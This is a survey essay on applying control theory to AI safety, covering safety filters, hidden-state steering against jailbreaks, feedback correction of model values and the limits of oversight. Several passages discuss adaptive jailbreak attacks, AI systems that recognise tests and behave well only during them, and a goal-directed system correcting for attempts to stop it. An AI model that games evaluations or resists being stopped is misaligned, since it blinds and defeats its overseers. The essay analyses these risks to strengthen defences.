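*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) brought performative prediction back into control theory by studying systems whose dynamics depend on the policy. For instance, other investors may copy a famous investor's strategy and so change how prices move, and pedestrians may behave differently around driverless cars.

Repeated identification and redesign can destabilise such a plant. Take x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) under u = −kx, and suppose that people react to the controller so that a = 0.9 + 0.5k. The engineer measures *a* correctly each time, then chooses the gain that would halve the state at every step if *a* stayed the same. The gains are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on towards 0.8, where the state does halve at every step. With a stronger reaction, a = 0.9 + 1.2k, the gains are 0, 0.4 and 0.88, and the state now grows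 by about 8 per cent per step, even though the plant was stable without a controller and each redesign was right for the data behind it.

Cai and colleagues give conditions under which a stable solution exists, meaning a policy that is optimal for the dynamics it causes. If the controlled plant is stable, such a solution exists when the sensitivities of the dynamics to the policy have a small sum over all time steps. If the plant is unstable, their condition requires the early sensitivities to be especially small, because an early change affects every later state. In their model, the policy changes the random variation in the dynamics around a fixed average. They argue that a shift in the average only calls for a different stabilising controller. Changing the controller works if the shift is known in advance, but if the shift depends on the controller, as in the example, a new controller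 causes another shift.

In some versions of performative prediction, the data depend on earlier data as well as on the deployed model. Near an equilibrium, these versions reduce approximately to the linear plant of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem in control theory, with the data as the state and the model as the control input.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows nonlinear dynamics, but looks for a single decision, rather than a feedback policy, that works well in the long run. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) deals with safety limits that must hold with a given probability when the decision changes the probabilities. For example, a speed that is safe at 99 per cent of crossings today may be less safe once pedestrians learn that the cars always stop.

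### Who knew the earlier work

Economists studied predictions that change what they predict long before machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to it. Simon was also one of the founders of AI and took part in the Dartmouth meeting two years later.

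The 42 references in Perdomo and colleagues' paper include sociological work on how economics shapes markets, but none of the papers from 1928 or 1954 and nothing on control theory. Their fixed-point argument therefore looks like a rediscovery of the economists' idea, although they went further by asking when retraining reaches the fixed point. Moritz Hardt, one of the four, had written a paper with Benjamin Recht in 2016, so the missing citations do not prove that the group was unaware of control theory. By 2023 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner were giving the economists full credit and explaining how their own setting differed. For example, a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the economists studied one forecast for everyone.

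Krueger and colleagues published seven months after Perdomo and colleagues but do not cite them, the economists or the work on closed-loop identification. They cite a 1965 paper by the control theorist Karl Åström, but only to define a type of decision problem. Åström later co-wrote a survey of identification that Gustavsson and colleagues discuss.

Machine learning researchers could have learned from control engineering that a model can fit perfectly under one policy and fail under the next, and how to remedy this. They could not have learned about the hidden incentive that Krueger and colleagues tested for, where learners change their data because it makes the task easier. A controller is supposed to change the plant's output, so engineers had no reason to treat this influence as a fault, and their identification methods simply fit the data they receive. Engineers also change the data on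 purpose when they probe a plant, but they do it to learn how the plant works.

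## Control theory applied to language models

Control theorists have begun to apply their methods directly to language models. They cite the older work, and some of them wrote it, so these ideas were imported rather than rediscovered. Most of the newer methods act while the model is running, whereas the earlier Safe RLHF added a limit on harm to the model's training. It is still unclear how much of a safety proof holds when the system being controlled is a conversation, because nobody can write down its equations of motion.

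### Safety in the loop between a model and its user

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that we can't judge a model's answer in isolation, because its consequences depend on what the user does next. In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, which sounds harmless, but a few steps later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start. The driver of the car approaching a wall faces a similar problem and has to brake well before anything looks wrong.

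Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, which they treat as hard constraints, separate from the preferences that a reward measures. They then write the conversation as a game:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviour of { min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(z(t)) }

Here *z* is the model's internal representation of the interaction and ℓ is the margin of safety. This is the safety value from reachability analysis, which Jaime Fisac had helped adapt to reinforcement learning in 2019. The user is treated as the opponent. The analysis assumes the user's worst response within a set that the designer considers plausible, whether or not the user is hostile.

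The value of a piece of advice depends heavily on that set. Suppose a ceramic bowl has a margin of 1 and a metal one a margin of −1. A child told to take a bowl might choose either, so this advice has a value of −1, the lower of the two. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl raises the value to 1 if the child follows instructions. But if the designer also allows for a child who ignores them, the more specific advice also has a value of −1, and the chatbot cannot safely suggest the microwave at all.

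Bajcsy and Fisac prove a theorem about safety filters for AI systems. Suppose the filter's monitor correctly predicts whether a fallback policy could keep the interaction safe, and the interaction starts in a state where the fallback could do so. The filter then prevents failure whatever the underlying model proposes and whatever the user does within the allowed set. However, "failure" means a state that the AI system classifies as a failure. If a chatbot doesn't classify metal bowls as dangerous, the theorem could hold even when one starts a kitchen fire.

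Bajcsy and Fisac report that GPT-4 recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, which they call anecdotal evidence that models may have the necessary common sense. They expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out rare disasters.

### A guardrail with a recovery policy

Bajcsy and Fisac also supervised the most detailed attempt to build such a filter, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a weakness of ordinary guardrails, which classify a model's output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe part. Blocking is a poor response if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle.

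The ReGuard guardrail defines failure by outcomes in the world instead of by the wording of an answer. For a car, the margin before failure is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard receives only text, such as a written description of the car's position or the contents of a web page.

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in simulators that return the true margin after each action. A language model normally gives every possible next token a score. The fine-tuning makes these scores estimate the safety value, using the discounted recursion from reachability analysis. The fallback policy takes the action with the highest score. A positive score indicates that an action leaves a way to avoid failure, so the guardrail lets the protected agent's proposed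 action through if its score is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback policy's action.

In the main test, a simulated car moves at a constant speed past two obstacles, and at each step the controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The task also rewards reaching the far end of the track, so a controller cannot score well just by avoiding crashes. The table shows how several controllers did when they drove the whole way themselves.

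| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| small network given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| language model trained to copy that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's results were fairly close to those of the network with exact information. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training on the task, and GPT-5 was allowed little reasoning, so their results are better evidence of the value of training on outcomes than of the limits of large models.

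ReGuard's monitor was much less reliable than its driving. It approved 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but it also approved 44 per cent of those from which the fallback went on to fail. The theorem assumes that the monitor never makes this mistake, so its guarantee does not apply. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that engineers could add a statistical one after training.

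ReGuard was also used to protect three other language models that were driving the car. It was compared with a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. Giving it a recovery policy hardly helped, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs on its own.

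The car covers 5 m per step and has a turning radius of 12 m. If it is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m, it must start its tightest turn at least 8.4 m from the obstacle's edge to miss it. A monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm at 5 m, too late for any recovery policy to help. ReGuard did better because Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the recovery policy together, so the monitor's warnings depended on what the recovery policy could do.

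In the shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total below $50. This also requires planning ahead, because an agent that wastes removals on cheap items may not get under budget. ReGuard succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts, the model it was built on from five, and GPT-4o, without any special training, from seven. Eight carts are too few for these differences to mean much.

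The third test comes closest to the microwave example. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver, played by another language model, instead of steering the car itself. The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. When the driver was told to obey only urgent-sounding advice and do the opposite of any other advice, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Pandya and colleagues included the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe.

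The simulated drivers also replaced the opponent in Bajcsy and Fisac's game. ReGuard learned to deal with particular drivers, whereas the original theory covers every response in a set. The idea of acting early enough to recover carries over to this work and clearly improves the results, but the original theory's proof no longer applies.

### Steering the hidden state

Other researchers intervene inside the language model. As a model writes, each layer of its network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. They can treat this list as the state of the system being controlled and each new token as a time step.

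*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses reachability analysis to predict offensive answers before the model has written them. A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, scores the text for offensiveness, and any score above 0.5 counts as failure. A neural network learns to predict the lowest safety margin over the rest of the answer if nobody intervenes. When the predicted margin falls below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to the model's hidden state and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

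On Llama2-7B, the monitor caught 98.5 per cent of unsafe answers and correctly passed 75 per cent of safe ones. The same classifier labels between 4 and 14 per cent of this model's answers as offensive, depending on the test set. Even at 14 per cent, only about four in ten alarms would be genuine. The warnings came on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

Steering produced safe answers to between 54 and 85 per cent of the prompts that had previously produced unsafe ones, depending on the model. The answers also became less coherent. For example, one included a request to imagine being in the shoes of a 5,000 mm snowstorm. The tweet classifier that defined failure during training also scored the results, so the experiment cannot detect harms that the classifier misses, such as politely worded instructions for a crime.

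Karnik and Bansal describe their value function as estimating the worst case, but they assume that the model always picks its most likely next token. This leaves only one possible future, so the worst case is just what the model will do. The analysis doesn't cover the way chatbots usually choose tokens, which is partly at random. It also relies on a hidden state that only summarizes what the model has stored about the conversation, so that state may not determine what comes next.

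Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, keep more of the mathematics. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains neural networks to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe answers and uses each network as a barrier function *b*. If the hidden state *h* is about to break the barrier condition, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

minimise ‖u − (h(t) − h(t−1))‖² subject to ∇b(h(t))ᵀu + αb(h(t)) ≥ 0

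The first expression is the difference between the corrected movement *u* and the movement the model was about to make. The slope ∇b points in the direction in which the barrier rises fastest, and α sets how strongly the method reacts. An explicit formula gives the correction, so each one takes 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP, an earlier method that encloses safe states within flat boundaries, took at least 140 milliseconds.

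Tran and colleagues prove that their correction preserves the learned safe set under a local approximation of how the hidden state moves. If the state is already outside the set, the violation shrinks exponentially. With the α of 0.01 used in the main tests, however, the violation need only shrink by about 1 per cent per token, so 37 per cent of it could remain after 100 tokens. The theorem also concerns hidden states that the networks classify as safe, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly guarantee that the text is safe.

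The table shows the difference this made in their experiments, measured as the share of attacks that got a harmful answer out of each model. The standard attacks are the same nine kinds that the researchers used to generate the training data, but they request different harmful behaviours. The adaptive attack is a new kind, which the attacker optimises against the protected model.

| Model | Standard attacks, unprotected | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unprotected | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
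|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

An adaptive attacker is much like the worst-case disturbance in robust control. BarrierSteer withstood such an attacker well on one model, partly on two, and poorly on Gemma, where the results also varied widely between training runs.

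Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 2.7 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless test prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 28 per cent without protection. At the default setting, three models largely kept their abilities, as Tran and colleagues say, but Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent.

Even so, the control theory makes the defence more effective. When Tran and colleagues used the same barrier only to detect danger and then pushed the hidden state in a fixed direction, the defence was much weaker. Barriers can also be combined, as in robotics. The researchers trained 14 separately, one for each category of harm, and merged them with a formula from the control literature. On average, a single barrier reduced harmful answers from 22.8 to 4.7 per cent, and the combination reduced them to 0.9 per cent.

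### Perrier's programme

Perrier wants to use control theory to organise alignment research as a whole. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical circuits through training and behaviour to regulation, and asks researchers to state which layer each safeguard measures and which it acts on. They could then check whether two safeguards help or obstruct each other. He proposes game theory for interactions between separate AI systems.

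He illustrates the approach with a toy model of two layers, training and behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here *w* is the list of the model's weights, *u* is the change training makes to them, and *y* is a measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score. The list *c* gives the known effect of each weight on the score, and ξ and *v* are Gaussian noise. A linear quadratic regulator moves the weights towards a target, while a Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score. With a single model weight and cost weights of Q = 1 and R = 2, the regulator would halve the distance to the target at every step. Perrier invokes the separation principle, a classical theorem that lets an engineer design the regulator and the filter separately and still get the optimal combination.

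Extending the example to more than one weight causes a problem. Suppose there are two weights, and the score is their sum. Weights of 5 and −5 then give the same score as 0 and 0. If independent noise of variance 1 disturbs each weight at every step, the difference between them drifts, and after 5,000 steps it will typically be about 100 away from the filter's estimate. Because the score contains no information about this difference, the filter's uncertainty grows without limit, and the steady-state filter that Perrier's solution requires does not exist. Control engineers call such a plant unobservable and have a standard test for it, which slightly supports Perrier's argument that alignment researchers should use their methods.

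The larger difficulty is with the target, since a designer who knew which weights make a model behave well could install them directly. Also, the score in a real network is not a linear function of the weights.

Perrier answers several objections to applying control theory to language models. One is that the models are too large and nonlinear. He replies that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertainty, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is right in principle, but a robust controller needs a stated limit on the approximate model's error, and he does not say how to obtain one for a language model. Another objection is that any formal objective invites reward hacking. He points out that this applies to every method based on optimisation, and that minimax designs can allow for it. He also thinks that experiments and interpretability, the study of what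 happens inside a network, should continue within a formal framework.

### Feedback on a model's values

A bolder proposal applies feedback control to AI systems that improve themselves. Developers would start with a reasonably well-behaved model, pause after each round of improvement, measure how far its values have moved, and use further training or direct edits to bring them back. This responds to a long-standing worry in alignment research that designers would have to give such a system exactly the right values at the start, since any small error could grow as the system rewrites itself. Supporters of feedback point out that spacecraft reach Mars through course corrections, without needing a perfect launch angle.

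Let the one number in the plant, *x*, be the distance between a model's values and the target, and suppose each round of self-improvement increases it by a fifth. As before, the policy u = −0.7x would halve the distance each round, and the developers would need only a rough idea of the growth rate.

This depends on *x* being a measurable quantity. A thermostat has a target temperature, but nobody has defined the target for a model's values precisely enough to calculate a distance from it. Supporters accept that they need a mathematical definition of the target and of deviations from it, but they have not supplied one. This seems the most serious gap, because without a target there is no error to correct.

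A poor sensor can also make the controller fail. If tests detect only a quarter of the deviation, the correction falls to 0.175x, and the distance grows by 2.5 per cent per round even though every reading looks small. A capable model might also recognise the tests and behave well during them. Supporters anticipated part of this objection and recommend many independent tests. They also point out that developers can inspect all of a model's weights and activity, which is more than engineers can do with most physical plants. But they concede that understanding this information will probably require large advances in interpretability.

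Simple controllers often work on systems that their designers understand poorly, provided that the system stays near its target and each correction pushes it in the right direction. This is a reply to the objection that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement. Developers could study both conditions on weaker models first. The second condition is hard to meet, because training that makes a model's answers look better may leave its aims unchanged.

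The argument is weakest if changes come in jumps. Near a target, a smooth plant behaves almost like a linear one, so a rough model is enough. But a new architecture or training method might change the plant altogether, and the old policy could then stop working, as u = −0.7x did at a coefficient of 1.8. Supporters suggest slowing or pausing the process if change is rapid, but developers would not learn from a pause how the new system will respond to their corrections. Keeping a copy of the previous version would help if they noticed the problem before the new one did any harm.

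Another argument is that closing the feedback loop makes a system with a bad goal more dangerous. A system that cannot observe the results of its actions needs someone else to improve it, and that person has a chance to notice that the goal is wrong. Once the system can measure its own success and adjust, it no longer needs that person. It would also correct for whatever gets in its way, including attempts to stop it.

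This does not refute the proposal, because the two sides mean different feedback loops. One side means developers measuring and correcting the model, while the other means the model measuring the world and correcting its own plans. But an AI system that improves itself would contain both loops, and the model's loop would probably run much faster than the developers' loop. Developers could keep up only if they could pause the model's loop while they measured, so the proposal relies on a model that lets them do this.

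## What control theory cannot handle

Control theory offers little help in defining the right values for an AI model, because its methods apply only after someone has chosen a cost function to minimise, a reference to follow or a set of failures to avoid.

### Choosing the goal

In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht warns that a designer who asks only for low cost gets something cheap and fragile. The designer has to put everything that matters into the cost, the constraints or the solution method. If a data centre's cost function covers temperature and electricity but not water, a plan that uses a thousand extra litres of water to save a little electricity counts as an improvement.

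One reply is that safety requires much less description than human values do. An airline, for example, can define a crash without deciding what makes a good flight. But the list of a chatbot's possible failures has no obvious end. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that such safety constraints are hard to write out in full by hand, and hope generative models can fill the gaps.

Any mistakes in the model then carry over into the set of failures. But reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because its reward also comes from people. Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine applies to both fields.

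### The good regulator theorem

Robust control, barrier functions and shields all need a model of the plant. In 1970 two cyberneticians claimed to have proved that no successful controller can do without one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They called regulation successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

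H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the regulator chooses R from the same three numbers, and the outcome Z is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If the regulator always chooses 0, the three outcomes are equally likely and the entropy of Z is 1.58 bits. If it chooses 0 when S is 0, 2 when S is 1, and 1 when S is 2, then Z is always 0 and its entropy is 0 bits.

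In the proof, a regulator that chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes in the same state can always lower the entropy of its outcomes by favouring the one that is more common overall. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 60–40 split has 0.97 bits. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions with the same outcome, and it loses nothing by picking one of them every time. This gives a rule, R = h(S), that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

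The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claims more than the paper proves. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof gives the regulator the state of the system, so the regulator never has to infer it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the regulator can ignore that state. If the outcome depends only on the regulator's action, doing the same thing every time is optimal, and this qualifies as a model under the theorem. The theorem also measures regulation by how predictable the outcomes are, and predictable outcomes may be bad. By this measure, a heating system that holds a room at exactly 40 degrees is better than one that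 lets it vary between 19 and 21.

In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later receives its task. Suppose the data give the chance of rain. If the only possible task is to carry an umbrella when the chance is above 30 per cent, a summary of "yes" or "no" is enough. If the task could be a bet at any odds, the regulator needs the exact probability, because some bets are worth taking at 41 per cent but not at 40. With a rich enough set of tasks, the smallest sufficient summary contains exactly what the data imply about the system, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model".

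*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but it makes the model partly a matter of interpretation. If a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can list the temperatures possible when the heater is on and those possible when it is off. The observer can then treat each list as the thermostat's "belief", and these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive. For some regulators the list includes every possible state of the environment, so the model is trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain simple artificial creatures that perform tasks without any apparent model.

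### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved that a controller for a linear plant can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, and keep doing so when the plant changes slightly, only if the controller contains a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

A constant push of 1 on the earlier plant shows how this works:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + 1

Under u = −0.7x, the gap settles at 2 instead of 0. The engineer can add a running total of past gaps, z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t), and use u = −0.7x − 0.1z. The total settles at 10, where the new term exactly cancels the push and the gap is zero. If the push were 3, the total would settle at 30. The engineer doesn't need to know the size of the push, but the controller needs a component that stays constant when the gap is zero, because the push is constant. To cancel an oscillating push, it would need a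 component that oscillates at the same frequency.

Wonham (2018) asserted the internal model principle for "a very general class of systems", linear or not, but the general versions need further assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine a version that assumes the controller observes the whole state of the plant, and they find another of its assumptions hard to motivate. They also show that the internal model in this version amounts to a very simple kind of belief, which changes over time but does not respond to observations.

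The internal model principle is stronger than the good regulator theorem but covers less. It requires a model of the disturbances, not of the whole world, and only for perfect regulation. It still seriously limits control of an AI system, because a designer who wants to cancel disturbances perfectly has to know in advance what kind they will be.

### World models in capable agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their theorems exclude tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment and thereby its reward, so they do not apply to feedback control.

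The 2025 paper does cover such tasks. It considers an agent that can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For instance, the agent may try to make a transition happen either at most *k* times in 40 attempts or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. If the transition's probability is 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than" for every *k* up to 11 and "at most" from 12 onwards. The observer can then estimate the probability by dividing the switching point, 12, by 40. With goals of 101 steps, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092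 for one that succeeds half as often.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely on some of them. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, because they can act optimally without revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the estimate is less accurate for random agents.

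Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract an agent's world model and use it to check whether its plans are safe. This would answer the objection that nobody can write such a model by hand, but the theorem is weakest where safety matters most. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at 101 steps is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare accidents. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, as did the exploration algorithms that Moldovan and Abbeel criticised, so it does not cover irreversible harm.

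### The cost of computing an answer

Even an exact model can be too large to use. A reachability grid with 100 points for each state variable needs a million cells for a plant with three variables and a trillion for one with six. At eight bytes per cell, those grids take up 8 megabytes and 8 terabytes. The simulated quadrotor that Yun and colleagues used has ten state variables, so its grid would take up 800 million terabytes.

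Planning is also hard when the controller cannot observe the whole state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it almost certainly takes exponential time in the worst case. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that the problem can be undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm solves every case. Recht concludes that a supposedly superintelligent optimiser isn't really solving these problems, and that "what it's actually doing is anyone's guess". But worst-case results are a poor guide to typical cases, and a controller can be safe without being optimal.

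Control engineers have responded by using learned approximations. In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin trained a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation at sampled states, which removes the need for a grid, and applied it to problems with nine and ten state variables. The network's errors have to be checked separately. If it makes no errors on about 3,000 random states, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong about fewer than one state in a thousand, but only if the plant reaches states about as often as they appear in the sample. An adversary could steer the plant to the states the network gets wrong. The backup filter that Yun and colleagues built avoids the problem by simulating a single escape route.

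### Drone racing

Reinforcement learning can also perform better than optimal control. Yunlong Song and colleagues at the University of Zurich compared the two in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). The learned policy beat both the optimal controllers and human pilots on a real racing drone, reaching 108 km/h and accelerations of more than 12 g.

"Reaching the limit in autonomous racing: Optimal control versus reinforcement learning" concludes that the learned policy won at drone racing because it had a better objective, not because it optimised better. Optimal control usually plans a path through the gates and then follows it. If the air pushes the drone off the path, the controller works to get back to it, even when a new line to the next gate would be faster. The learning agent was rewarded directly for progress through the gates, so it could take the new line. Domain randomisation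 also made it less sensitive to errors in the model.

Later work supports this explanation and narrows the gap. In 2024 Maria Krinner and colleagues, several from the same laboratory, presented MPCC++, a predictive controller with about the same lap times as the best learned policy. It treats the gates as constraints, corrects its model using flight data, and uses lap times to tune its settings. It never hit a gate in their tests. Learned policies have also continued to improve. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors.

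Control theory can compete with reinforcement learning when engineers give it the right objective and a model partly learned from data. Drone racing suits both methods unusually well, because lap time is exactly what everyone wants to minimise and a crash destroys only a drone.

### A plant that detects measurement

Most control theory assumes that a sensor reading means the same thing whether or not anyone is running a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately broken this assumption with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned up its diesel cars' pollution controls for it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

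An AI system might learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test, without anyone programming it to. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of all other tasks. If it recognises no tests, 100 of them will almost certainly expose the misbehaviour. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 per cent, and overseers would need about 10,000 tests to be as sure as before. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will expose the misbehaviour, which control engineers would call unobservable.

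Overseers can also watch the system while it works, but how well this works depends on how much they can see. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by observing the model. This does not show that the model is hiding anything, because a sensor can get worse without the plant intending it, but the controller loses information either way.

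Game theory offers a partial reply. Overseers could check a random share *q* of the system's real work, so that it cannot tell a check from ordinary use. If misbehaviour gains the system G when nobody checks and costs it L when somebody does, it does not pay as long as

qL > (1 − q)G

If a system would lose nine times as much from being caught misbehaving as it would gain from going undetected, checking slightly more than 10 per cent of its work is enough to deter it. The method fails if the overseers cannot recognise misbehaviour, if the system has nothing to lose, or if a single undetected act does irreversible harm.

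A stricter design would treat the AI system as the opponent in a worst-case game, the role that Bajcsy and Fisac give to the user. If a safe system and an unsafe one can produce the same measurements, the overseers can permit only actions that would be harmless from either. This is sound but restrictive. Bajcsy and Fisac report that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people have often made automated systems too cautious even in ordinary situations. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² and has to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment must slow to about 3 m/s by the time it is a metre from one. Bajcsy and Fisac want designers to learn from data how much pessimism is appropriate, but a system that behaves differently during tests would corrupt that data too.

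### Slow overseers and requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he published in 1956, seems to rule out human oversight of fast systems altogether. It applies when different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. In that case,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Under Ashby's law, a regulator with two responses to six disturbances cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than three. An agent that takes one of ten actions every second can produce 10⁶⁰ different sequences in a minute. An overseer who says yes or no once a minute has two responses, so at least half that number of outcomes would remain.

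Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. An off switch does not meet this condition. A circuit breaker has only two positions, yet it protects a house against any overload because opening it always stops the current. Overseers who want only to keep a system out of a set of failures therefore do not have to match its variety, but those who want to steer everything it does would have to. Both must act before the damage is done. A breaker does so because an engineer chose its limit in advance and it trips by itself.

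The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) shows more directly what slowness costs. Suppose each correction leaves a fraction *e* of the gap, and the overseer acts only once every *m* steps. The gap shrinks over time only if

e × 1.2ᵐ < 1

An overseer who acts at every step can leave up to 83 per cent of the gap uncorrected. One who acts every 10 steps can leave at most 16 per cent, and one who acts every 30 steps can leave only 0.4 per cent. A slow overseer can still regulate a fast system, but this requires far more precise corrections and a plant that can tolerate the swings between them.

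### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, is an ambitious attempt to work within these limits. It proposes that a high-stakes AI system should come with a world model that describes how its actions affect the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

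The guaranteed safe AI proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues extends the structure of a barrier function or a shield to AI systems in general, and it also needs a specification and a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help produce these. A proof is usually much easier to check than to find, so a powerful AI system that nobody understands could write the proof and a small, trusted program could check it. This would ease the computational problem. It would help less with the specification and the world model, because checking a proof does not show whether either of them is right.

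Critics concentrate on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most involve things too complicated to model accurately. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty and that a verifier can reject whatever it cannot prove safe, although for a question like the DNA one it might then reject nearly everything.

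The approach looks more promising for limited systems with physics that engineers already understand. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple, to develop the tools and try them on problems such as balancing electricity grids. ARIA also funded Cifuentes's theorem. No developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

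## How the ideas travelled and what the gaps cost

Critics of reinforcement learning claim that its safety researchers unknowingly repeated older work, and that this harmed the field. Checking the reference lists of safety papers is a partial test of the first claim.

| Older work | Newer work | Does the newer work cite the older? | Kind of match | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener on machine purposes, 1949–64 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | yes | import | a machine that stays uncertain about its goal |
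| Kalman's inverse problem, 1964 | Ng and Russell, 2000 | unclear | unclear | finite states, arbitrary rewards |
| Feldbaum's dual control, 1960 | Hans and colleagues, 2008; Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012 | apparently not | partial rediscovery | irreversible harm |
| H-infinity control, 1981 | Morimoto and Doya, 2000; Pinto and colleagues, 2017 | yes | import | an opponent that learns |
| Altman's constrained decision processes, 1999 | Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | yes | import | neural network policies |
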